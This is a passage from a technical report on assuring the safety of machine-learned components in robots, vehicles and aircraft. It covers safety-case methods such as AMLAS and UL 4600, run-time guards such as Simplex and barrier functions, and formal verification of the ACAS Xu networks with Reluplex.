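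AMLAS covers only the learned component, so York published a companion method called SACE in 2022 for the rest of the system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised it this July in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Its eight stages run from describing the setting and finding dangerous scenarios to testing the finished machine, and developers use AMLAS for any learned component. The top of the safety argument has two branches, one for operation inside the stated setting and one for operation outside it. The warehouse robot's developer would therefore have to show that the robot detects when it has rolled through an open door into the loading yard, and that it then keeps the risk low. SACE assumes that someone has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means, which the guidance says can be extremely difficult.

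### UL 4600

The main American standard of this kind is UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, which Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case built from claims and uses light road vehicles as its worked example. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, led its development. Underwriters Laboratories quotes him as saying that safety cases avoid "overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". A third edition added self-driving trucks in 2023.

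UL 4600 still has long lists, but they cover topics to consider, such as cyclists or construction vehicles, rather than techniques to apply. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* states in its scope that these lists are incomplete and that meeting the requirements may not be enough for an acceptable safety case. This is a sensible response to the problem of hazards that nobody listed, and the lists at least let a developer start from other people's experience.

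Compliance with UL 4600 is checked less strictly than compliance in aviation. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that a company audits itself and then has an independent assessor review the result. The assessor may be a company employee, though Koopman encourages using an outside firm. A company that passes receives no special certificate and need not tell anyone. Conforming to UL 4600 is therefore not the kind of certification an airliner needs, unless a regulator decides to rely on the assessor's finding.

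### A vehicle that learned by trial and error

The 2021 version of AMLAS focused on supervised learning. In 2025 York researchers adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and called the result AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. In its arena are one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could harm the cargo, all in random places. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. It has three safety requirements:

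- it must reach the goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions;
- it must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones;
- it must hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

In ordinary AMLAS, the developer next collects three sets of data. A policy generates its own data as it drives, so AMLAS-RL replaces the three sets with three plans. The *training plan* describes the simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the developers will record. In this case, a run could last 500 steps, twice what the energy allows, so that the vehicle could explore more. The *internal test plan* consisted of 1,000 random missions. A separate team wrote the *verification plan*, which the developers could not see. It included 500 random missions, another 250 that start close to the obstacle, and a calculation with the probabilistic model checker PRISM.

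This was the largest change, and most of the other stages needed only small adjustments. The policy's requirements were the same as the vehicle's, because the policy controls everything the vehicle does. The log of errors during deployment has to record sequences of actions, since a single action may look harmless by itself.

The developers then wrote a reward that gives the vehicle points at each step for getting closer to the goal, and subtracts 0.1 points for being in an unsafe zone or 10 for hitting the obstacle. This reward doesn't express the 20-step limit, because the penalty for the twenty-first step in a zone is the same as for the first. The policy also couldn't have kept to the limit by counting steps, because it has no memory and its only input is 48 distance readings.

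| Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 missions) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones: no more than 20 | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Hit the obstacle: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

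The developers took the first column to indicate that the vehicle met all three requirements and passed it on. The results from the random verification tests and the model checker seemed to support that conclusion, but the results from starts near the obstacle did not. The York researchers concluded that the vehicle had failed the first two requirements in that situation and advised going back to the third stage to reconsider all three plans.

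### Checking the numbers

The developers' test does not establish the 60% success rate. With 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the usual approximation puts the lowest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, at:

0.602 − 1.645 × √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000) ≈ 0.577

The true success rate could therefore be as low as 57.7%. A vehicle with a true rate of 59%, which is below the requirement, would do at least this well in almost a quarter of such tests. The tested vehicle would have needed about 626 successes to pass convincingly. If the observed rate had stayed at 60.2%, the developers would have needed about 162,000 missions to show that the true rate was at least 60%.

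Model checking doesn't remove the statistical uncertainty. The verification team ran 5,000 missions to estimate how likely the vehicle was to move from one simplified state to another. PRISM then calculated the success rate exactly, but from estimates that contain sampling error. Even if all 5,000 missions counted as direct tests with 60.4% success, the lower confidence limit on the success rate would be 59.3%.

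The second requirement has a more basic problem, because it limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the team reported an average. Suppose the vehicle spent 21 steps in unsafe zones on three missions out of four, and none on the fourth. The average would be 15.75, slightly better than the developers' result, yet the vehicle would break the limit on three-quarters of its missions. The model checker also calculated an average. The assessor needs the share of missions that went over 20 steps, which the team could have counted from the same runs.

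An average can disprove the claim, however. Missions that started near the obstacle averaged 23.48 steps, so some must have exceeded 20, which is a clear failure. The 57.6% success rate in the same tests is weaker evidence, because a vehicle with a true rate of 60% would do that badly in about a quarter of 250-mission tests. It is also unclear whether the 60% applies to every kind of start or only to missions as a whole. Sending the design back was still right, because the developer has to show that the vehicle is safe.

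The results are best for the third requirement. On random missions, the collision rate is below 10% by a reasonable margin, although the 7.56% figure can't be exact because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 missions. Near the obstacle, the upper limit on the collision rate is just over 10%, so those tests don't settle whether the requirement is met.

The published formulas also contain slips. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative penalty, so the vehicle would gain 10 points for a crash. The PRISM properties swap the labels for "goal" and "collision", so they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the team ran the formulas it intended. But an assessor often has only the documents, and a safety case containing the printed formulas would support the wrong claims.

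The York researchers used the vehicle to illustrate a method, and nobody proposed to certify it. They also assumed that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which let them avoid one of the hardest questions. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

### The charge of confirmation bias

Critics of safety cases would see confirmation bias in what happened to the 20-step limit. A developer who sets out to show that a system is safe looks for figures that support that conclusion, such as 15.94, which is below the limit. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the bias among four common criticisms of safety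 cases. Another is that their value depends on the surrounding regulatory culture.

Critics of safety cases most often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts how one caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave's official review, which Hawkins quotes, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic, has used such failures to argue that safety cases encourage people to assume safety and then document it.

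Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, so both sides can cite the accident. Wilkinson, reviewing one of Leveson's papers for its bearing on offshore oil and gas, objected that it gave too much space to this one notorious failure and did not show that safety cases don't work. That objection is fair, but supporters of safety cases have offered little evidence that they do work. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander, all from York, acknowledged in *Safety Cases* (2021) that the usual justification consists of some theory and "a variety of plausible, common-sense arguments". Safety cases were therefore applied to learned policies when the support for their effectiveness was still largely argument.

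One defence against a flattering choice of tests is to have a separate team do the testing. This partly worked in the York example, where the separate team chose the difficult starting conditions that exposed the vehicle's weakness. But that team also misread a requirement in the same way as the developers, by comparing an average with a limit. Independent testing is less help with this kind of shared error.

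As a second defence, Hawkins proposes that developers challenge their own argument as they write it. After each new layer of claims, they list the ways in which it might be wrong. A challenge can be evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of one mission with 25 steps in unsafe zones. It can also be a flaw in the link between evidence and claim, such as using an average to support a claim about the longest mission. Developers must then answer each challenge, change the design or arrange to monitor for the problem in service, and keep a record for the independent reviewer. Hawkins also wants developers to separate claims about hazards from claims about good procedures and qualified staff, because the latter can obscure the main argument.

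Hawkins tries this on an imaginary insulin pump. The first draft covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. When the developers look for challenges, they find that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions, and they add this as a fourth hazard. The example is convincing, but Hawkins does not test whether real developers find more faults this way. People who can't see a weakness in their argument won't list it as a challenge, so the method still relies heavily on the outside reviewer.

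Britain's military regulator accepts safety cases for AI, but cautiously. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists AMLAS among the guidance that developers may consider. Developers who can't comply with the usual rules because no suitable AI standard exists can still use a safety case to argue that the system is safe, provided that someone keeps monitoring the aircraft for evidence against that argument. The regulator recommends that early projects use fixed models and methods such as supervised learning. It also suggests adding safety monitors, built by traditional methods, to limit what the whole system can do.

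## Leaving the policy unproved and guarding it at run time

The monitors that the Military Aviation Authority suggests and the "governor" in RAIN's white paper both supplement other evidence about a learned component. Some safety engineers would rely mainly on such monitors. In their view, nobody has to prove anything about a learned policy if a simpler mechanism, verified by ordinary methods, can stop it from doing serious harm. Engineers call this *run-time assurance* because the check takes place while the robot is operating.

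Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the strongest case for this approach. They argue that engineers need a near-complete understanding of a critical component's behaviour to vouch for it, and that nobody has this for a trained network. They conclude that developers should trust the network as little as possible and guard it with less complex parts, some of which they can assure by conventional methods. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is required.

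Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the guard gets no harder as the policy grows more complicated, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the policy changes. By contrast, a count of failure-free test hours has to restart each time the policy is retrained.

### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design is called *Simplex*. A warehouse robot built this way would have a primary controller (the learned policy), a backup controller that applies the brakes, a monitor that watches the robot's state, and a switch. Ten times a second, say, they would go through these steps:

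1. The policy outputs a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be, and how fast it would be moving, a tenth of a second after obeying.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup controller could still prevent a collision from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes the policy's command to the wheels. If not, the switch applies the brakes.

The third step requires more than the absence of a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could save. They reserve the term *safe set* for the states from which the backup can keep the system out of danger indefinitely.

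To prove that this works, suppose the robot starts in the safe set. If the policy's command would keep it there, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over and, by definition, keeps the robot in the safe set. Either way the robot is still in the set a tenth of a second later, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The proof doesn't depend on the policy's parameters or training, so it holds for any policy, including one that outputs random commands. It does assume that the sensors, the brakes and the monitor's model of the robot are good enough.

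The primary controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive. A system called Auto GCAS, fitted to the fleet less than two years before, predicted that the jet would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without any proof that the pilot would fly safely or any model of what pilots do when unconscious.

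Auto GCAS also shows how much tuning a guard needs. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots could switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers measured when pilots felt they had to recover from a dive and set the system to act later, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

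Designers must also decide when to give control back. An *unlatched* switch returns it as soon as the danger clears, which can make the machine switch back and forth between controllers. A *latched* switch waits until a further condition is met. Auto GCAS, for instance, holds its manoeuvre until the flight path is clear of the ground.

### A braking example

Requirement R1 told the warehouse robot to stop within half a metre of an obstacle, which was enough at 1 m/s. A learned policy might choose a higher speed, so the monitor has to calculate the stopping distance for whatever speed the robot is doing. If the robot takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a m/s², a robot travelling at v needs:

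D(v) = v·t + v²/(2a)

With the earlier figures of 0.2 s and 2 m/s², and with a person who may be walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s until it stops, the distances are:

| Speed | Reacting | Braking | Total, fixed obstacle | Total, approaching person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m | 1.57 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 1 m | 1.4 m | 3.32 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.25 m | 2.85 m | 5.57 m |

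Suppose the robot is 1.7 m from a shelf and moving at 2 m/s. If the policy commands a steady speed, the robot will be 1.5 m away at the next check and will need 1.4 m to stop, so the command passes. If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the robot will be just under 1.5 m away but will need 1.52 m, so the brakes come on.

A programmer can write this monitor in a few lines of code. A reviewer can read them, trace them to R1 and test them on either side of the limit, as certifiers have always asked. The old methods work again because the requirement now applies to the monitor rather than the network.

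The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are accurate. On a wet floor where the robot brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 2.4 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the monitor assumed a dry floor and started braking with 1.4 m left, the robot would hit the shelf at about 1.4 m/s. The developer can assume the worst floor in the building, but then the robot will slow down earlier than necessary everywhere else.

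### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the policy's command completely. A *control barrier function* lets a filter adjust the command by as little as possible. Engineers define a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

The robot may approach the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer. At the edge, h is zero, so h can't fall any further and the robot can't cross. (In the general form, α is a function, not just a constant.) Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command.

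For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from an obstacle at distance d, h can be d − 0.5. Driving towards the obstacle at speed v makes h fall at rate v. With α set to 1 per second, the inequality becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s at a distance of 2.5 m, 0.5 m/s at 1 m, and 0 m/s at 0.5 m. If the policy asks for 1.5 m/s at 1.2 m, the robot drives at 0.7 m/s instead.

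The value of α must be small enough that the robot can slow down as fast as the speed limit falls. At 2 m/s, this limit falls by 2 m/s every second, which is the most the brakes can manage even with no reaction delay. With α at 2, the robot could still be moving at 2 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, and would then have to brake at 4 m/s². It cannot brake that hard, so the guarantee would fail. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty for a machine with many joints is finding a large safe set in which some permitted command always exists.

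Engineers disagree about which method is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues say barrier filters remove the abrupt switching, or chatter, of Simplex but require more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a problem with barrier filters too, and prefers Simplex where computing power is limited. Safe robots can also get stuck. If a box blocks the aisle and the policy keeps commanding "forward", the filter will keep reducing that command to zero. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) list such deadlocks as an open problem and say the main obstacle to wider use is machines with many variables or only a partial view of their surroundings.

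### Tests on aircraft and vehicles

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the largest test programme in this area, Assured Autonomy. Its first phase lasted 18 months and covered aircraft, land vehicles and undersea vehicles, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020).

In the aircraft tests, a Boeing network used images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aeroplane's distance from the runway centreline, and a controller used that estimate to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was for the aeroplane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The learned part was perception, but a bad estimate led directly to bad steering.

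*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the guard, which engineers at Collins Aerospace built. The guard estimated the aeroplane's position in three other ways, using satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional software that looks for the painted line. A selector used whichever estimate was most trustworthy at each moment, and a second module ordered normal speed, slow or halt. The engineers generated both modules from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aeroplane makes fewer needless stops on a runway.

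To test the guard, the engineers deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aeroplane safe. In a live exercise with a small aircraft, the system also steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured the camera.

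These demonstrations show that the guard can catch a gross fault that its designers planted. Cofer's presentation gives no count of runs, missed faults or false alarms, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. DARPA's programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work, including better coverage of hazardous scenarios, remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world use.

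Researchers from HRL Laboratories fitted an off-road military vehicle with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical model used in their proofs. This addresses the wet-floor problem, because a proof about braking no longer applies once the real brakes stop matching the model. Another group used a learned component to guide an undersea vehicle along seafloor infrastructure without a map.

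Later tests used guards to check learned decisions at run time. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a neural network planned how an aircraft should avoid an intruder, and a conventional planner produced an alternative. The guard predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether they would stay far enough apart, and chose between the plans. Engineers again included a deliberately defective network. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports on controllers that learned by trial and error to inspect a spacecraft, with drones standing in for the spacecraft.

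Someone still has to decide which limits the guard should enforce. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applied a formal hazard analysis to a learned autopilot for formation flying, then specified a guard that prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a geofence (a boundary defined by coordinates). Choosing the limits raises the familiar problem of listing hazards in advance, though the list can be shorter when it covers only what the machine must never do.

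Aviation has a standard for such guards, ASTM F3269, which first appeared in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft. According to Cofer, the goal is for the FAA to accept a monitor built to the standard as sufficient, so that developers can keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues call run-time assurance a near-term path to certification, but add that it is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

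### A robot arm that learned from demonstrations

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements, taken on a robot arm working within reach of people. The arm's policies learned by imitation from 50 demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table, and it was not allowed to touch the person. In another, it took a block from someone's hand, and in the third, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The last two tasks allowed contact, but only below a set energy.

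Each policy outputs a short sequence of movements. The filter turns the sequence into a path and adds a stopping motion along the same path. Up to a thousand times a second, it calculates all the space the arm could occupy before it stops and all the space the person could reach in that time. If the two spaces overlap and the arm could hit the person too hard, the filter carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

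The researchers ran each combination 30 times with the filter and 30 times without:

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in violation without filter | Time in violation with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Handover | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, larger general-purpose model | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

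A violation here means that a harmful collision was possible in the worst case, not that one happened. Without the filter, every run contained a violation.

The filter brakes the arm without changing its path because a learned policy can fail in positions that its demonstrations never covered. A barrier filter tends to push the arm into such positions by moving it sideways, away from the person. In the sorting task, the arm succeeded 43% of the time with a barrier filter and 80% with path-following brakes, a difference too large to attribute to chance even with 30 runs each. The researchers also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing down would not itself make those inputs unfamiliar.

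With about 120 runs on each side, the true difference in average success could be about ten percentage points in either direction. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs with its usual controller and no guard, but in only about 70% with the guard. Most of this loss came from converting the policy's commands into the joint movements that the filter needs, and little came from braking.

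The 120 runs without a violation are weak evidence by themselves, because the filter could still fail in 2.5% of runs. The main support for the filter is the proof, which assumes that the arm follows its path closely, that people move no faster than a stated limit, and that the sensors measure people's positions to within a known error.

The results also explain why Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. At the sorting task's average of 33 seconds per run, an arm that worked without breaks and needed rescuing in every run would rely on its guard about 110 times an hour. A guard that failed in one rescue out of 10,000 would then fail about every 90 hours, though few of those failures would injure anyone. If the policy needed rescuing once a day, the same guard would fail about once in 27 years.

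### Why factory standards can accommodate learned motion

Römer and colleagues took their limits from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. Its *speed and separation monitoring* method requires the robot to stop completely before a person can touch it. The last column of the braking table shows this calculation. Its *power and force limiting* method allows contact if the robot can't hit hard enough to cause pain or injury.

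Neither method depends on how the robot chose its movement. For an unobstructed blow to the hand, the researchers used an energy limit of 0.265 joules, which allows a moving part with an effective mass of 2 kg to travel at about 0.5 m/s. If the robot could trap the hand against something, the limit drops to 0.014 joules, which allows the same part about 0.12 m/s. A safety controller can enforce these speeds whether the command comes from a hand-written program or a network.

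*ARC* treated the lack of rules for decisions as a gap in ISO's robot standards, which cover collision forces and emergency stops. ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025 and added the material on shared workspaces. The standard relies on protective stops, speed limits and separation distances that are separate from the program choosing the movements. The gap is convenient for learned motion in a factory because a manufacturer could replace that program with a learned policy and keep the same safety functions, as long as the policy cannot alter them.

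The assessment of the workplace might still have to change. How much energy is safe depends on the shape of whatever touches the person, as Römer and colleagues note, so a speed that is harmless for a blunt gripper may be dangerous once the gripper holds scissors. Unlike a conventional program, which picks up what its programmer specified, a general-purpose policy may pick up anything within reach. The integrator has to prevent that or set the limits for the most dangerous object in the room.

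European law similarly treats the safety function separately. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 with its main rules applying from January 2027, requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, and machinery that contains them. A learned policy that only moves boxes, guarded by a conventional laser scanner, would not itself make this assessment necessary. A learned person-detector that triggers the emergency stop might, although it is debatable whether the wording covers a network that the manufacturer froze before sale.

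### When stopping is dangerous

All these methods need a safe state to fall back on. For a robot arm or a warehouse robot, that usually means standing still, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m up, the fall releases about 530 joules, about 2,000 times the limit for a blow to the hand. Not all of that energy would go into one person, but the emergency stop could easily do more harm than the movement it interrupted.

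ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. In the meantime, engineers can keep people further away than the robot is tall, or have it kneel before it loses power. Aeroplanes can't simply stop in mid-air either, so Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that fly in safe circles instead.

But kneeling takes working motors, sensors and a balance controller. Developers often train balance controllers by reinforcement learning, so the simple backup may be another learned policy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks each plan from the backup while the machine is running, so nobody has to verify the backup beforehand. If a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In the paper's case study,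 groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The method depends on predicting accurately what a plan will do, which is harder for a foot slipping on a wet floor than for an aircraft in open sky.

A fallback can also be wrong for the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that misjudged what had happened and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian along the street. Pulling over is a sensible response to most faults, but choosing correctly here required detecting that someone was underneath the car.

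### What the monitor cannot see

The taxi's error began in perception, where the dependability argument is weakest. Bloomfield and Rushby separate systems that are "assuredly" guarded from those that are not. A drone's geofence belongs to the first group because the drone can check its coordinates without recognising anything, and so does a virtual cage that keeps a robot within a fixed area. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to find them first, usually with a learned detector, so the detector's mistakes also affect the car's guard.

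In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by machine learning. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so failed to predict her path. A verified braking rule using the same predictions would have been just as wrong.

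One remedy is to detect obstacles without identifying them. A laser scanner can detect that something is 1.4 m ahead, and the robot can brake whatever it is. This works well in a warehouse aisle, but on a road the robot would brake for plastic bags. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a simple guard of this kind also misses some hazards. They suggest combining different kinds of sensor and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-understood pieces. Both measures reduce the trust placed in learned perception without removing it, and different sensors can still fail together in fog.

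Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can really define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. On the taxiway they could, because satellite navigation and a runway database provided an independent check on the learned component's output. Pedestrian detection can't be checked the same way, because no database lists where pedestrians are.

Other harms have no spatial boundary. A hospital robot could hand a patient the wrong medicine slowly, gently and at the correct distance, and none of the monitors described so far would stop it. A guard can also check conditions that aren't geometric. For example, the robot could scan the barcode on the packet, compare it with the prescription and keep its gripper closed if they don't match. This check takes a few lines of readable code and works for any policy.

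The barcode check catches only the mistake that somebody anticipated. It won't catch the right packet going to the wrong patient, or a drink that the patient is not allowed before surgery. A developer can add a wristband scan for the first and a rule for the second, but each new rule needs a fact that the robot can check reliably. As the robot's job becomes more varied, more of those facts have to come from learned perception, and it becomes harder to keep the guard simpler than the policy it guards.

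## Proving properties of the trained network

Where a simple guard is not enough, some researchers prefer to prove properties of the policy itself. Nobody can read a trained network, but it is a fixed set of arithmetic operations, which a computer can analyze without knowing their purpose. Aviation already accepts proofs about code in place of some reviews and tests, under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C. A similar proof about a network would give an assessor a result that holds for every input in a range, including inputs nobody tested. It would not need the beliefs and plans that a model checker examines in a rational agent.

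### A proof by cases

Much of this work concerns networks built from *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), neurons that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula.

Suppose a network sets the warehouse robot's speed, in metres per second, from its distance d to an obstacle:

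```
h1 = max(0, d - 0.5)
h2 = max(0, d - 2.5)
speed = h1 - h2
```

To prove that the robot never exceeds 2 m/s, go through the four combinations:

| h1 | h2 | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | up to 0.5 m | 0 |
| on | off | 0.5 m to 2.5 m | d − 0.5, so at most 2 |
| on | on | above 2.5 m | (d − 0.5) − (d − 2.5) = 2 |
| off | on | impossible | none |

The limit therefore holds at every distance. The first row also proves requirement R1, because the speed is zero everywhere up to half a metre. Testers can again infer from zero speed at 0.49 m that the speed is also zero at 0.3 m, as they could when the code was readable. The same method would have exposed the faulty network in the neuron-coverage example.

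The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Tools save work by calculating rough bounds first. For distances up to 10 m, h1 is at most 9.5 and h2 is at least 0, so the speed is at most 9.5 m/s. That bound is correct but too loose, because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same distance. The tool then splits the problem on h2. If h2 is off, the distance is at most 2.5 m, so the speed is at most 2 m/s. If h2 is on, h1 must be on too, and the speed is exactly 2 m/s. The tool therefore doesn't need to split on h1.

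### A collision-avoidance policy, first as a table

The best-known test of these methods is a policy that keeps aircraft apart. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS to prevent mid-air collisions. Its successor, ACAS X, has a version for crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, and one for drones, ACAS Xu. Instead of writing the new decision rules by hand, engineers described how encounters between aircraft unfold, with probabilities, and set penalties for collisions and for needless alerts. A program then calculated a score for each action a in each situation s:

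Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward or penalty. The sum averages over the situations s′ that might come next, assuming the aircraft then takes the best available action. The results go into a table, and the aircraft looks up its situation and takes the action with the highest score.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table for ACAS Xu's horizontal manoeuvres. Seven quantities define a situation, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. For each situation, the table scores five possible actions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed entries where the scores changed smoothly, which left 120 million situations and 600 million scores,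 but these still took up over 2 GB. Older certified aircraft computers needed a table under 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

The researchers therefore trained a network to reproduce the table. With an ordinary loss function, the network matched the scores well but gave different advice in more than a quarter of the situations where the table's advice was to turn. A loss function that penalised changes in the ranking of actions raised agreement to between 90% and 94%. The network was 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. In simulated encounters it did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out the jumps between table entries.

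This network made decisions, unlike most of the learned components certifiers had discussed. Its inputs were a few physical quantities, so people could state precisely what it should do.

### What Reluplex proved

Engineers had replaced a single network with 45 small ones to speed up the calculation, each covering one combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lost their vertical separation. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

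Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that would violate a property. It lets some neurons temporarily break the max(0, x) rule, then corrects them. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repeated corrections have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. If the search covers every case without finding a violation, the property holds.

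The researchers checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on just one. They included:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is straight ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Holds on all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, keep the score for "clear" within a set limit | 45 | Holds on 41, unfinished on 4 | 4.6 days |
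| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise that again or "clear" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

The failure in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table, as simulations had already suggested, and its developers planned to retrain it. Another property required that "clear" never be the worst-scoring action when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but people judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which the property had not allowed for.

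These results also required some trust in the tool. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

### Why the table went into the standard

RTCA published a standard for ACAS Xa in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu in 2020. Both use tables, while the networks became mainly a benchmark for verification research.

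People can't read 600 million scores any more easily than they can read a network, but a program can check every entry in a table because the table is finite. For a situation between entries, the system uses the nearest entry, so checking the entries covers every score it can use. A network can match the table at all 120 million points and still behave differently between them. Katz and colleagues objected to relying on simulation for this reason, since the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work could not rule out faults in a continuous function.

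The table's origin is also easier to check than the network's. An assessor can question the written probabilities and penalties, and another team that repeats the calculation should get the same scores, whereas repeating the training would usually produce a different network. The code that looks up a score is short and ordinary, so DO-178C applies to it without difficulty. The network's main attraction was that it saved memory, but buying a bigger computer was probably easier for a manufacturer than winning approval for a new kind of software.

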